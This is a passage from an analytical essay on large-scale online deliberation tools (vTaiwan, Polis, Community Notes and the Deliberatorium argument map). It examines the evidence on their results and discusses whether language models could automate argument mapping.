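Its best-known case, in 2015, was about how to regulate Uber. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers and advertised on Facebook for other participants. According to Small and colleagues, close to 2,000 people took part, and 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed about half the statements, and the software dropped everyone who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 participants.

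Voters split into a group that favoured Uber and a group about twice as large that opposed it. But almost everyone approved of seven statements, including one that private passenger vehicles should be registered. Tang took these statements into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted regulations along the same lines. None of the argument-mapping platforms has such a clear example of officials using what a large crowd produced.

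MIT Technology Review describes participants refining their statements until both sides could accept them. If that is accurate, few participants did the refining, since only about one in 20 wrote anything. Some of the agreement was also vague. A taxi driver and an Uber driver can both agree that the government should set up "a fair regulatory regime" while disagreeing about what would be fair.

In *Participation At Scale Can Repair The Public Square*, Gardels reports Tang's claim that people always end up agreeing on most of the statements within three or four weeks. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, so agreement on most statements is normal on Polis and less impressive than it sounds. The seven statements from the Uber vote still had to be turned into rules in the talks that followed.

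### vTaiwan's decline

By August 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 cases, and its website reported that 80% of them had led to "decisive government action". In one of the remaining cases, in March 2016, about 450 people used vTaiwan to break a long deadlock over selling alcohol online, and within weeks the government had put their proposals in a draft bill. A new government then took office and withdrew all pending bills, including this one, which never became law.

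Many accounts say that 200,000 people took part in vTaiwan. Democracy Technologies, a news site, gives that number as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list in 2020. This is more plausible, because even if all 26 cases had drawn as many people as the Uber case, and nobody had taken part twice, the total would be about 52,000.

Officials never had to act on vTaiwan's results. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, called it "a tiger without teeth". Noveck quotes him in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* as saying it had not been used for any major decision since 2018. A draft of the book *Plurality*, which a volunteer posted in a g0v (2024) chat, attributes vTaiwan's decline to the intensive effort it required, its narrow scope and the government's freedom to ignore it.

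Some of the work moved inside the government. Tang said in an interview on archive.tw (2020) that a network of officials had handled 60 cases with a process largely inspired by vTaiwan. The government also runs Join, a petition site where agencies must respond to any proposal with 5,000 signatures. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 proposals, or about 2%, had reached that number, according to the European Democracy Hub.

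vTaiwan itself is now a small volunteer project. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that it has five to seven active contributors, about 50 participants per event and no direct government support. The volunteers still have some influence, and say that Taiwan's human rights commission used some of their feedback in its recommendations on a law about AI. Working notes on g0v's site suggest that they were still active in 2026.

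Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs also still consults the public, and its website lists "alignment assemblies", which are consultations about AI, among its major policies. But its call this year for civic technology projects, *MODA Launches 2026 Civic Tech Pilot Field* (2026), is about disaster resilience. There is no sign that statement voting has regained the role in national lawmaking that it had in 2015.

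Voting on Polis was as easy in 2019 as it had been during the Uber case, so the effort of contributing can't explain vTaiwan's decline. A much better explanation is that vTaiwan's process had no link to decisions.

### Crowds and moderators

Polis has hosted conversations far larger than any known argument map. The largest in Gelauff's data was for Aufstehen, a left-wing German movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. That conversation drew 33,547 participants and more than two million votes, which meets Grossi's standard of tens of thousands of users.

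Most conversations are much smaller. The median had 332 participants, even after Gelauff excluded 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters. Voting typically lasted 11 days, and only about 8.5% of participants came back for a second session. The Polis software has lasted 14 years, but each conversation is usually a one-time event.

Voting is also a smaller contribution than adding a point to a map, and only 15.8% of participants wrote a statement. If the share was the same for Aufstehen, about 5,300 people wrote one, still many times the number who worked on the map in Naples.

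Because most people only vote, moderators have much less to read. The 119 conversations had 113,628 participants and 43,542 statements, including those the conveners wrote, or about 0.4 per participant. At that rate, 10,000 participants would produce about 3,800 statements. Checking them at three minutes each would take 190 hours, about one-fiftieth of the 9,400 hours needed for 10,000 authors who posted as often as the students in Naples. The work still grows in proportion to the number of participants.

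The moderators' decisions are no easier, however. In Gelauff's data, they rejected 45% of the statements that participants submitted. *Moderating Democratic Discourse with LLMs* (Bhatia and Sukthankar, 2024) reports that moderators removed 289 of 896 statements in a Polis conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and 294 of 752 in a set of conversations in New Zealand. Under Polis's guidelines, moderators should remove statements that are irrelevant, repeat an earlier one or contain several ideas, so they still have to deal with duplicates and statements that combine ideas, two of the main difficulties of mapping.

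A moderator's wrong decision can also do more damage on Polis than on the Deliberatorium. Deliberatorium moderators told authors what to fix, but Polis doesn't tell participants whether a moderator has accepted or rejected their statement, and they can't edit it.

### How the choice of statements affects the result

Polis can only find agreement on statements that somebody has written. In the Uber case, people who opposed Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers "have bad manners", but they accepted that taxi services could improve. If nobody had submitted the milder statement, the two groups would have looked further apart.

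The result also depends on which statements people see. In conversations where new statements kept arriving, the median participant voted on only 15% of those available. Polis chooses what to show next at random, but gives each statement a weight of

[a(1 − p)(1 + E)(1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²,

where a is the estimated share of voters who agree, p is the estimated share who pass, E measures how well the statement separates people on the map, and S is the number of votes so far. The last term gives new statements a chance to be seen.

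The formula favours popular statements. If ten people have all agreed with one statement and ten have all disagreed with another, a is 11/12 for the first and 1/12 for the second. If the statements are otherwise equal, Polis is 11², or 121, times as likely to show the first one next. A few early voters can therefore cause Polis to rarely show a statement that later participants would have liked. Gelauff also found that a bug made Polis ignore these weights from March 2025 to July 2026, so recent conversations worked differently from older ones.

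To test how much missing votes matter, Blair and colleagues used complete sets of votes from experiments that let people approve of several candidates during the 2002 and 2007 French presidential elections. They deleted votes in a way that imitated Polis. When few votes were left, Polis's ranking of the candidates was negatively correlated with its ranking from the complete data. A typical Polis data set contains about 15% of the possible votes, which is within the range where the rankings became unreliable.

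The test probably exaggerates the problem. Voting on 15% of 12 candidates means voting on about two, while voting on 15% of 128 statements, the median number in Gelauff's data, means voting on about 19. But even with complete data, Polis ranked François Bayrou, a centrist who had the highest approval of any candidate in 2007, 11th out of 12 because of how it had divided the voters into groups.

The groups are not very stable. Each time votes come in, Polis starts from its previous result, so the groups can depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes and matched Polis's reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Polis also always looks for at least two groups, even if everyone broadly agrees. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one "right way" to find them.

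Blair and colleagues propose scoring statements without fixed groups. For each statement, their method takes every other statement in turn, splits people by whether they agree with it, and measures how much support the first statement has on both sides. It then averages the results. The method was much more robust to missing votes, but its scores still depend on which statements people submit. If ten of them are nearly identical, the same disagreement counts ten times.

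### Community Notes

Community Notes has taken bridging to a mass audience. Contributors on X, formerly Twitter, write short notes that add context to a misleading post, and other contributors rate the notes helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system began as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar systems.

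Polis puts people into groups, while Community Notes gives each rater a position on a continuous scale, which it learns from their past ratings. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) lists the five quantities in the model, which predicts user u's rating of note n as

m + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.

Here m is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms. The software picks the values that best fit the ratings.

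As a simplified example, suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, m is 0.3, and 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1. All 100 rate a note about a faked photograph 0.8, so its intercept is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its viewpoint factor is 0. A partisan note gets 1 from the 80 and 0 from the 20, so its average is also 0.8. But its intercept is 0.2 and its viewpoint factor is 0.5, because 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the 80 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the 20. If the threshold for display were an intercept of 0.4, X would show only the note about the photograph.

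Most notes never get that far. In practice a note needs at least ten ratings, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system. Among human-written notes with ten ratings or a verdict, raters found 10.4% helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, and reached no consensus on the other four fifths.

In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), human-written notes that won approval took a median of 5.9 hours to do so. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, but a note comes too late for people who have already read the post.

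Since September 2025, outside developers have been able to run AI programs that write notes. People still do all the rating, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed. Each program has to pass checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on its ratings. It can submit up to 50 notes a day if its helpful notes outnumber its unhelpful ones by 10% of the total, and up to 500 if the margin is 20%. In February 2026, X added notes that its model Grok drafts and contributors improve through ratings and suggestions, a process described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

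The number of notes on display each day had risen by 86% by September 2026. In June, the Community Notes team's own AI program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed. Its notes received only 22% of the ratings, partly because the program deletes notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after three ratings. Other AI writers may do less well. In the field test, raters approved 13% of AI-written notes and 18% of human ones, though the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings.

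AI has made notes much quicker to produce, but the system still needs enough volunteers to rate them. Miller and colleagues treat raters' attention as the scarce resource and designed much of their program to avoid wasting it.

Community Notes also avoided the cold-start problem that hurt Arbital and other sites. A note appears under a post that people are already reading, so its writer doesn't have to attract an audience or decide where the note belongs. This fits both the view that mapping took too much work and the view that contributors gained too little, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

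### What votes leave out

Suppose two people disagree with the statement "The government should tax carbon." One thinks the tax would hurt poor households, and the other thinks it is too weak and wants to ban coal. Polis records both votes as −1. Blair and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own method, which can't show whether people disagree because of ideology, because they care about different issues or because they are voting strategically.

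Participants can submit their reasons as separate statements, such as "Higher energy prices hit poor households hardest," but nothing links that statement to the tax. An analyst may notice that people who agree with the statement tend to oppose the tax, but that doesn't prove it is their reason. Someone else might reply that the government could return the money to poor households. A participant who sees the objection may never see this reply, which an argument map would show directly underneath.

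An official who reads the Polis results can therefore learn what each group thinks, but has to guess what would change its mind. vTaiwan's volunteers try to fill this gap by holding a meeting after the vote. They use language models to help summarise each group's position, then pick the most divisive statements to discuss. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how moderators invite people from different opinion groups to explain their reasoning, and how everyone then votes again. These meetings recover some of the reasons, but, like dialogue mapping sessions with Compendium, each one needs facilitators and has room for only a small part of the crowd.

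## Whether maps produce better discussion than forums

Most of the explanations so far assume that a finished argument map is worth having. If a map is no better than a forum thread on the same subject, people had good reason to stay on forums, which would largely explain why mapping platforms rarely scaled. Klein and his colleagues tested whether maps are better by giving some people the Deliberatorium and others a forum.

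### The Italian Democratic Party experiment

In the early 2010s, Italy's established parties were losing ground to the Five Star Movement, which campaigned mostly online. Insieme per il PD, an online community within the centre-left Democratic Party, wanted a way to consult its members. Raffaele Calabretta, of Italy's National Research Council, had proposed the *doparie*, in which party supporters debate and vote between elections on questions that divide their politicians. In spring 2012 he ran one online with Klein and Paolo Spada, then a researcher at Harvard, mainly on which electoral law Italy should adopt.

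In a preliminary report, *Enabling Deliberations in a Political Party Using Large-Scale Argumentation*, Klein, Spada and Calabretta (2012) wrote that over 400 members were involved. They knew of no earlier systematic comparison between large-scale mapping and an ordinary web forum. Klein, Spada and Paulson (2023) gave a fuller account in *From Shouting Matches to Argument Maps*, a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Collective Intelligence for Democracy and Governance*.

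According to the chapter, 640 people signed up. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 160, each with a similar mix of ages, education and influence within the party. Two groups used the Deliberatorium, and the other two used a forum made from the same software with the map taken out, so the two sites looked much alike. Map users followed the Deliberatorium's usual rules, and moderators certified each post. On the forum, moderators only removed spam and abuse.

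The discussion lasted three weeks and was followed by a week of voting. Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) notes that the vote was not binding and that the organisers had told members not to expect much influence on the party's programme. The volunteers had an average age of 48, and two thirds were men. About 58% had studied beyond high school, compared with 33% of Italians.

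Of the 640 people who signed up, 373 logged in at least once and 194 wrote at least one post. The chapter reports that 30% posted, which is the share of everyone who signed up; among those who logged in, it was 52%. Elsewhere the chapter counts 152 participants on each platform, and 95 people answered the final survey. It is unclear how the preliminary report arrived at more than 400.

### How the researchers measured good discussion

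Before the experiment, the researchers and party leaders agreed on what would count as good deliberation. People should need little training to contribute, treat one another with respect, and argue about substance instead of personalities. They should also respond to other people's views as well as give their own, and cover all the main topics by the end.

The researchers used the site's logs to count posts, ratings and logins. Moderators turned the finished forum discussion into a map so that the researchers could compare what people had written on both platforms using the same counts. Participants also answered 19 questions about how well they had understood one another, how well they had worked together and how easy the platform was to use. Finally, the researchers scored the posts with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how toxic a comment is.

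| Measure | Forum | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Fewer than half as many as on the map | More than twice as many as on the forum |
| Arguments people gave for their own ideas | More | Fewer |
| Viewing and rating other people's posts | Less | More |
| Logins per user | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Average toxicity | About twice the map's | About half the forum's |
| Users' opinion of the platform and the collaboration | Better | Worse |
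| Moderators' work during the discussion | 3 hours | 42 hours |

The forum's large lead in ideas may be partly due to repetition. Quinto (2020), in *Reply structure and participation in online conversations enabled by argumentation platforms*, analysed the same experiment and found that the forum had more redundant ideas than the map. If about three quarters of the forum's 290 ideas were repeats, the two platforms had roughly the same number of distinct ideas, but if only a few were, the party may have lost many proposals by using the map.

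Repeated ideas also make it harder to interpret the number of arguments per idea. Suppose ten forum users each propose copying the German electoral system and give one reason, which makes one argument per idea. If a moderator merged the ten proposals, there would be up to ten arguments per idea, although nobody had said anything new. The map would have needed about 3.7 times as many arguments per idea as the forum to have more arguments in total, so "more than twice" doesn't show which platform's users made more arguments.

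The fall in arguments for one's own ideas, which the researchers called self-arguments, is also not clearly an improvement. A forum user might write, "We should copy Germany, because its system is proportional and its governments are stable." A moderator would map this as one idea and two self-arguments. On the Deliberatorium, the same person would have had to write three posts and might have stopped after the first. Fewer self-arguments could therefore mean that people listened to one another more, or that they gave fewer reasons for their proposals.

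Participedia offers a similarly simple explanation for the extra ratings: a post with a single point is easier to rate. But Quinto also looked at who replied to whom and found another difference in the map's favour. A few people were at the centre of the forum discussion, while on the map more people linked groups that otherwise had little contact. This suggests the map got people to respond to views from outside their own circle.

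Moderating the map took 42 hours, or about 17 minutes per participant, compared with just over a minute per participant on the forum. Most of the moderation came in the first week, while people were learning. Turning the forum discussion into a map took another 160 hours, so anyone who wanted a map would have saved about three quarters of the work by using the Deliberatorium from the start. Someone who only wanted a short summary might not have needed those 160 hours.

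All these comparisons are less certain than they would be if the 640 volunteers had worked independently. People in a group respond to one another, so one lively or bad-tempered member can affect everything the group writes. For most of these measures it is safer to count each group as a single participant, which leaves four. There are six ways to choose which two groups get the map, so even if the map made no difference, both map groups would do better than both forum groups one time in six.

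### Why the accounts differ in tone

The researchers have described these results differently. *Supporting argumentation in online political debate* (Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues, 2017) first reports that the forum produced more activity and ideas and that its users thought they had collaborated better. It then reports that the map reduced self-arguments and encouraged people to view and rate others' posts. *Supporting large groups in e-deliberation through online argumentation platforms* (Spada, Klein and colleagues, 2014) instead stresses that good online deliberation is possible and that the choice of platform made no significant difference to activity. Klein, Spada and Paulson concede that the map was less intuitive, but emphasise that its users kept coming back, interacted more and were more respectful.

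The accounts seem to disagree about which platform had more activity mostly because they are based on different measures. Forum users posted more ideas, while map users did more viewing and rating. Forum users also logged in about a fifth more often, and whether to call this "more activity" or "no significant difference" is partly a matter of emphasis.

The papers also had different lead authors and readers. Luca Iandoli, who led the 2017 paper, had already assessed how well mapping tools support collaboration in *On online collaboration and construction of shared knowledge* (2016), which may be why he emphasized users' experience. Klein, who led the chapter, built the Deliberatorium, and the handbook is meant to encourage officials and activists to try new methods. These are guesses about motives, but Klein and Spada co-authored all the accounts, so the papers probably don't disagree about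 the findings.

The 2017 paper's emphasis is more useful for explaining why maps stayed rare. Volunteers decide whether to return to a platform partly by how it felt to use, and forum users had the better experience. The map's users kept returning for three weeks, though the researchers had expected the extra work to drive them away. But these users were party members who cared about the subject and knew they were in a study, which Participedia suggests may have kept them going.

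The survey may also understate how much people disliked the map. Only 95 of the 640 volunteers answered it, and those who disliked the map most had probably left by then.

The chapter recommends using a forum to collect ideas and then a map to weigh the most promising ones. This advice fits the results, though the experiment didn't test the combination.

### The toxicity trial

Map users in Italy may have been more respectful because moderators checked every post and coached the people who wrote them. *The Medium is the Message* describes a later trial by Klein that had no moderators on either platform. More than 400 people used a forum and more than 400 used the Deliberatorium to discuss eight New York Times articles, on subjects such as parents who distrust vaccines and Britain's nostalgia for its past. Klein recruited them through social media advertisements. A later journal version adds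 that the discussions lasted two weeks, that participants were unpaid, and that over 80% of map users followed the required format correctly.

Perspective scores each comment from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The 915 forum posts averaged 0.19, and the 812 map posts averaged 0.14. Klein reports that the forum's average was 30% higher, although the rounded scores give 36%. Posts scoring above 0.3, which he counted as highly toxic, were about twice as common on the forum.

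The journal version also reports standard deviations of 0.16 for the forum scores and 0.12 for the map scores. The averages differ by about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest. Both averages were low, so a reader would probably notice the smaller number of very rude posts more than any change in the typical post.

The two versions differ on who took part. In the first, almost everyone lived in the UK, while the second lists 284 of the 800 participants as from the UK, 198 from the United States and 105 from Australia. Both describe the trial as randomised and the two groups as demographically matched, but neither explains how Klein assigned people to the groups.

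Klein reports odds of less than 1.5 in ten billion that a difference this large would arise by chance. The calculation treats every post as independent, but people were answering one another, and a single quarrel can produce dozens of rude posts. The real uncertainty is much larger than his figure implies. Still, the map also had less toxicity in the Italian experiment, which involved different people and a different subject, so chance is a less likely explanation.

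### The attention war

Klein explains the difference by how people get noticed. On a forum, each new post pushes earlier ones out of sight. Someone who wants readers can get them by being more extreme than everyone else. This starts what Klein calls an "attention war", in which others become more extreme to compete and the discussion gets nastier.

On a map, a point stays in the same place however many others people add, so contributors can't make it more prominent by being louder. Readers can also see whether anyone has supported the point with arguments, so Klein expects contributors to do better by being convincing.

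The argument is plausible, but the trial shows only that discussion on the map was less toxic, which could have other causes. Users had to label their posts as questions, answers, pros or cons, which may have led them to write more formally. They were also responding to a point instead of a person. Some of the rudest people may have found the map too much trouble and left. A third group, using a forum with the same required labels, would help separate these explanations.

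If the attention war makes people ruder as comments pile up, toxicity should rise as a forum discussion gets longer and stay fairly level on the map. Klein could check this with the posts he already has, but his averages cover the full two weeks, so they don't show how toxicity changed over time. The earlier research reviewed in the journal version is mixed. Politicians' rude tweets get more likes and reposts, which fits this explanation, but comments deep in a Reddit thread tend to be slightly less toxic than those near the top.

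### What the toxicity score misses

Perspective also makes some obvious mistakes. In one of Klein's examples, a user sarcastically called another "a quote unquote expert", and the comment scored only 4 out of 100. A sympathetic comment to someone who had been insulted scored 76, apparently because it repeated the insult. Klein says in the journal version that spot checks showed the program was good at detecting open abuse but less good at detecting irony and sarcasm.

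People also disagree about what is toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley et al.) surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, young adults, and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to call a random comment toxic. A single toxicity score can't represent all of these standards.

Such mistakes would mostly cancel out if they were equally common on both platforms, but rudeness on a map may be harder to detect. A forum user might write, "You anti-vaxxers are idiots," while a map user might enter a con that reads, "Parents who distrust vaccines are incapable of assessing evidence." The second is nearly as insulting but contains none of the words that usually signal abuse. If map users tended to write like this, the scores would exaggerate the improvement. Human readers could check for this by rating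 a sample of posts without knowing which platform each came from.

### What students learn from mapping

The other main evidence that maps improve reasoning comes from teaching. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) combined 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course based on mapping. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, a unit that allows results from different tests to be compared. The gain averaged 0.85 in the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity and the instructors were skilled at it.

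A gain of 0.7 standard deviations would raise an average student's score above about 76% of the class's starting scores. Students gain about 0.11 from a semester of college alone, and about 0.34 in critical-thinking courses of all kinds. Van Gelder concluded that intensive mapping was one of the most effective methods known for teaching critical thinking.

These figures are probably somewhat too high. None of the 26 studies was a large randomised trial, many were unpublished, and students may do better on a second test for reasons unrelated to the course. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a large review of critical-thinking teaching in which the average gain was 0.39 in before-and-after studies and 0.30 in true experiments. If the mapping results are inflated by the same proportion, the gain of 0.7 would fall to about 0.54, still well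 above the average for other teaching.

More recent research hasn't settled the matter. In 2025, Chang and colleagues considered the studies too varied to combine into a single figure. In one of the larger studies they describe, 190 students in China used a mapping tool before writing in English, and their arguments improved.

Even if students' gains from argument mapping are real, they don't show that a crowd would reason better with a map. Students map whole arguments week after week, and an instructor corrects their mistakes. Someone on a public platform might add three points in an evening and never return. Users also get less practice at sorting out an argument when the platform does more of that work for them.

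The studies also give each student a critical-thinking test alone, so the scores don't measure most of what can go wrong in a group. A thousand excellent reasoners could still repeat the same well-known facts and overlook an important one that only one of them knew. A map could help by putting that fact where everyone would see it, but the test scores wouldn't show this benefit if nobody's reasoning improved.

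### Whether maps lead to better decisions

Much of the evidence on the Deliberatorium comes from its designer, Klein. He co-wrote the main reports on the Naples trial and the Italian experiment, and he ran the toxicity trial. In the journal version of that trial, he declares that he owns stock in a startup that sells software based on an earlier version of the platform, and that he is its chief scientist. Van Gelder's project at the University of Melbourne likewise developed the mapping software that its students used.

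Designers often test their own software in a small field, where few other people have the software or the interest to test it. This didn't stop Klein and his colleagues from publishing the finding that people preferred the forum. But designers are likely to measure what they built their software to improve. Another team might have counted the different ideas, or asked members a month later what they remembered.

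Researchers have hardly measured whether large groups make better decisions with maps. Klein argued that mapping would help people solve problems such as climate change. Civility, more ratings and fewer self-arguments might all help, but a polite and thorough group can still choose badly. In Naples, experts judged the students' map comprehensive, but that doesn't show whether it helped anyone make a better decision.

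The Italian experiment ended with a vote on electoral laws, but the chapter doesn't report which law either side preferred. It would be hard to judge which choice was better anyway, since party members can reasonably want different things from an electoral system. According to Participedia, the effect on the party was unclear, and Klein himself felt the Deliberatorium helped people generate ideas but did not necessarily lead to more decisions.

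Researchers could test this better by asking groups to forecast something, such as next year's inflation, and comparing the forecasts with what happened. For questions without a right answer, each group could write a proposal for outside experts to judge without knowing which platform the group had used. Researchers would also need more groups. If the Italian researchers had divided their 640 volunteers into eight groups of 80, with four on each platform, the chance of every map group beating every forum group by luck would have been one in 70 instead of one in six.

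## Whether language models remove the work of mapping

In the Italian experiment, moderators needed 160 hours to turn the finished forum discussion into a map. If a language model could do that job in minutes, people could write as they liked on a forum and still get a map. This would remove most of the work that drove contributors away. It might also help with motivation, since people will do a one-minute task for a much smaller reward than a ten-minute one.

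### From a comment to a map

An automated system would handle a comment, such as the earlier one about making biofuel only from waste, in six steps.

1. Collecting. The contributor writes the comment in ordinary prose, or says it aloud and the software transcribes it.

2. Unbundling. A model splits the comment into its three points and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone.

3. Classifying. The model labels the points as a con, an idea and a pro.

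4. Matching. The program looks for points already on the map that mean the same thing, even if they share no words with the new ones.

5. Placing. The program links each new point to the one it answers, supports or opposes, and adds an issue if none of the existing ones fits.

6. Correcting. The contributor looks at the result and fixes any mistakes.

*Guided Sensemaking* describes a design that covers all of these steps for written text. While someone writes, one program draws a private map of the draft and another generates questions about it. In the paper's example, a student writes that collaborative documents can be confusing, especially large spreadsheets, and gets a question about whether the confusion comes from working together or from the spreadsheet. After the student revises and submits the text, a third program adds the points to the shared map and merges near-duplicates, with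 links back to the original posts.

The private map gives people a chance to catch errors in how the program has interpreted their points. But the program places and merges those points only after people submit them, so they would have to come back to check the result. The questions are also meant to slow people down and make them think, which could improve what they write but uses up some of the time that automation saves. The paper presents a design without a trial, so it is unclear how well any of the steps would work.

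### Splitting and labelling

Klein has since tested whether a model could take over some of the Deliberatorium moderators' work. In *Moderating Large Scale Online Deliberative Processes with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Babatunde, Nnanna and Klein (2025) had ChatGPT-4o split up contributions that contained several ideas and sort the ideas into solutions, metrics and barriers. They compared different wordings of the instructions and concluded that the model could do both the splitting and the sorting successfully. These jobs are close to the two that Klein had called easy for people, so the result tells us less about deciding where points belong, which he had called a skilled art.

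In 2019, after the yellow vest protests, France held the Grand Débat National, a national consultation. Its online questionnaires, each on one of four themes, ended by asking people whether they had anything to add. For *The GDN-CC Dataset*, Lequeu, Labat and colleagues (2026) hired five political science specialists to annotate 1,231 of the answers. The specialists split each answer into single-topic units and marked which parts were solutions, statements (feelings or observations) and premises (reasons or evidence). A language model then rewrote each unit to make sense alone, and the specialists corrected the rewriting. The answers contained 2,285 units, or almost two each, and one answer contained 11.

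The specialists did not always agree on how to split answers into units. The researchers measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when one person marks a unit that the other doesn't. The specialists scored 0.72 when units counted as the same if they overlapped by at least half, but only 0.42 when units had to match exactly. By the overlap measure, GPT-4.1 scored 0.75 against the specialists, and a small French model trained on the specialists' work scored 0.82. The models therefore agreed with the specialists about as much as the specialists agreed with one another.

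Labelling was harder for everyone. The specialists agreed well on solutions (0.80), but less on premises (0.61) and statements (0.52). "The bus no longer comes to my village" could be an observation or a reason to restore the service, and only a reason would become a pro on an argument map. GPT-4.1 scored 0.76 across the three labels, and a small model trained for the task did about as well.

Wider research supports this. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies of models that analyse discussions and found that they matched humans at marking the structure of arguments. Newer models have since outperformed the models tested, so splitting and labelling are probably no longer serious obstacles.

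### Reasons that nobody gave

When rewriting people's points, the model sometimes added analysis or conclusions that were not in the original, although it was instructed not to. This less obvious problem accounted for 72% of the errors in the 100 rewritten units that Lequeu and colleagues examined, all of which the specialists had needed to correct.

Suppose someone writes only "Bring back the village bus," and the model adds "so that older people can reach a doctor." The addition is sensible, and the writer might agree with it. But it could become a separate pro on the map, and an official would then think a citizen had raised the problem of access to doctors. A human moderator could make the same mistake, but a model can make it thousands of times before anyone notices.

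Training a small model on the specialists' corrections helped a great deal. The trained model added material in only 2% of its rewritings, compared with 19% for GPT-4.1, but it misunderstood or left out something in 12% of cases, mostly by oversimplifying.

The researchers then used small models to turn almost 240,000 answers into 300,748 units. If the error rates stayed the same, about 6,000 of these units contain reasoning that nobody expressed, and about 36,000 lose or distort something. Both rates come from a check of 100 units, so the totals are rough. The people who wrote the answers in 2019 could have spotted many of these mistakes, but the models processed the answers years after the consultation ended.

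The automated version also seems to have lost some reasons. Premises (reasons) made up 21% of the labelled parts in the specialists' sample but 12% in the automated version, while statements (observations) rose from 21% to 31%. The program may often have mistaken reasons for observations, though some of the change may be because the specialists' sample had a different mix of themes and lengths.

The data may exclude the hardest answers. The consultation had received 355,000 answers. The researchers removed duplicates and any answer shorter than 30 characters or longer than 600, although long answers are usually the ones that most need splitting into separate points.

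### Matching and placing

A program can find duplicates by meaning if it uses a language model to turn each point into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Points with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can match "Biofuel makes food more expensive" with "Energy crops push up grocery bills." A computer can quickly check the roughly 4.5 million pairs formed by the 3,000 posts in Naples, which are too many for any moderator to compare.

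Even if the program wrongly matched only one pair in 10,000, it would find 450 false duplicates among the Naples posts. A stricter threshold would reduce these but leave more real duplicates on the map. False duplicates are worse because merging them can remove somebody's point, while missed duplicates waste readers' time. A safer design would therefore have the program suggest merges for a person to approve, which brings back some of the moderators' work.

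Lequeu and colleagues found that splitting and rewriting answers made it easier to group similar opinions. They showed a language model pairs of texts from different groupings and asked which pair was more coherent. It chose pairs of single-topic units over pairs of whole answers 84% of the time. When the researchers regrouped the units using their rewritten versions, the model chose the new groups 90% of the time.

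This is good evidence that models can sort opinions by subject, but a map needs finer distinctions. "Raise the carbon tax" and "Abolish the carbon tax" could reasonably share a group because they are about the same subject. On a map they have to be separate ideas, with different arguments under each.

Placement also requires a program to take account of everything else on the map. Korre and colleagues found that models do worse when they judge a whole discussion, especially how varied and informative it is, and have trouble with irony and humour. Klein once used software to suggest where posts belonged, but switched it off because it was not accurate enough. Today's models are almost certainly better, but the French study did not go beyond grouping opinions, and *Guided Sensemaking* leaves testing its placement program for later.

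A fair test would have several people place the same 200 points on an existing map, then check whether a program's placements match theirs as often as theirs match each other. Klein's experience and the French labels both suggest that people would often disagree, so a program could do as well as a person and still produce a map that many readers found confusing.

Automation makes placement matter less to contributors. They no longer have to guess which branch a stranger would have chosen, because the program can search the whole map for them. It can also show the same point in two places. But a misplaced point can still mislead readers. If the program puts the objection about food prices under the wrong idea, it will look as if no one has objected to growing crops for fuel.

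### Who chooses the questions

Someone also has to decide which questions go at the top of the map. In *Guided Sensemaking*, the organiser sets the main question. The French consultation came with four themes: taxation and public spending, the organisation of the state, democracy and citizenship, and the ecological transition.

Suppose a villager complains that a fuel tax punishes people who have no bus service. Filed under taxation, the complaint is an argument for a tax cut. Filed under the ecological transition, it looks like opposition to climate policy, and filed under the organisation of the state, it looks like a request for better public transport. All three classifications are reasonable, but each would send the complaint to different officials and suggest a different remedy.

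A model can help by proposing questions based on what people have written. It can also redraw the map quickly, so organisers could publish one version arranged by theme and another by who would have to act. Before language models, each extra version would have taken moderators many more hours. But having several versions doesn't settle which one the government should use to make its decision. Lequeu and colleagues argue that people must be able to supervise and challenge every step of such a process, and that it must be clear who is accountable for each. If a model picks the questions and nobody reviews them, it is unclear whom the villager should complain to.

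The choice also affects minority views, which Enríquez and colleagues warn are often underrepresented both in the text that models learn from and in the summaries they write. An argument map partly protects against this, because a point needs only one supporter to get its own place. The protection fails if the program merges an unusual point into a similar, more common one.

### Using a list of arguments behind the scenes

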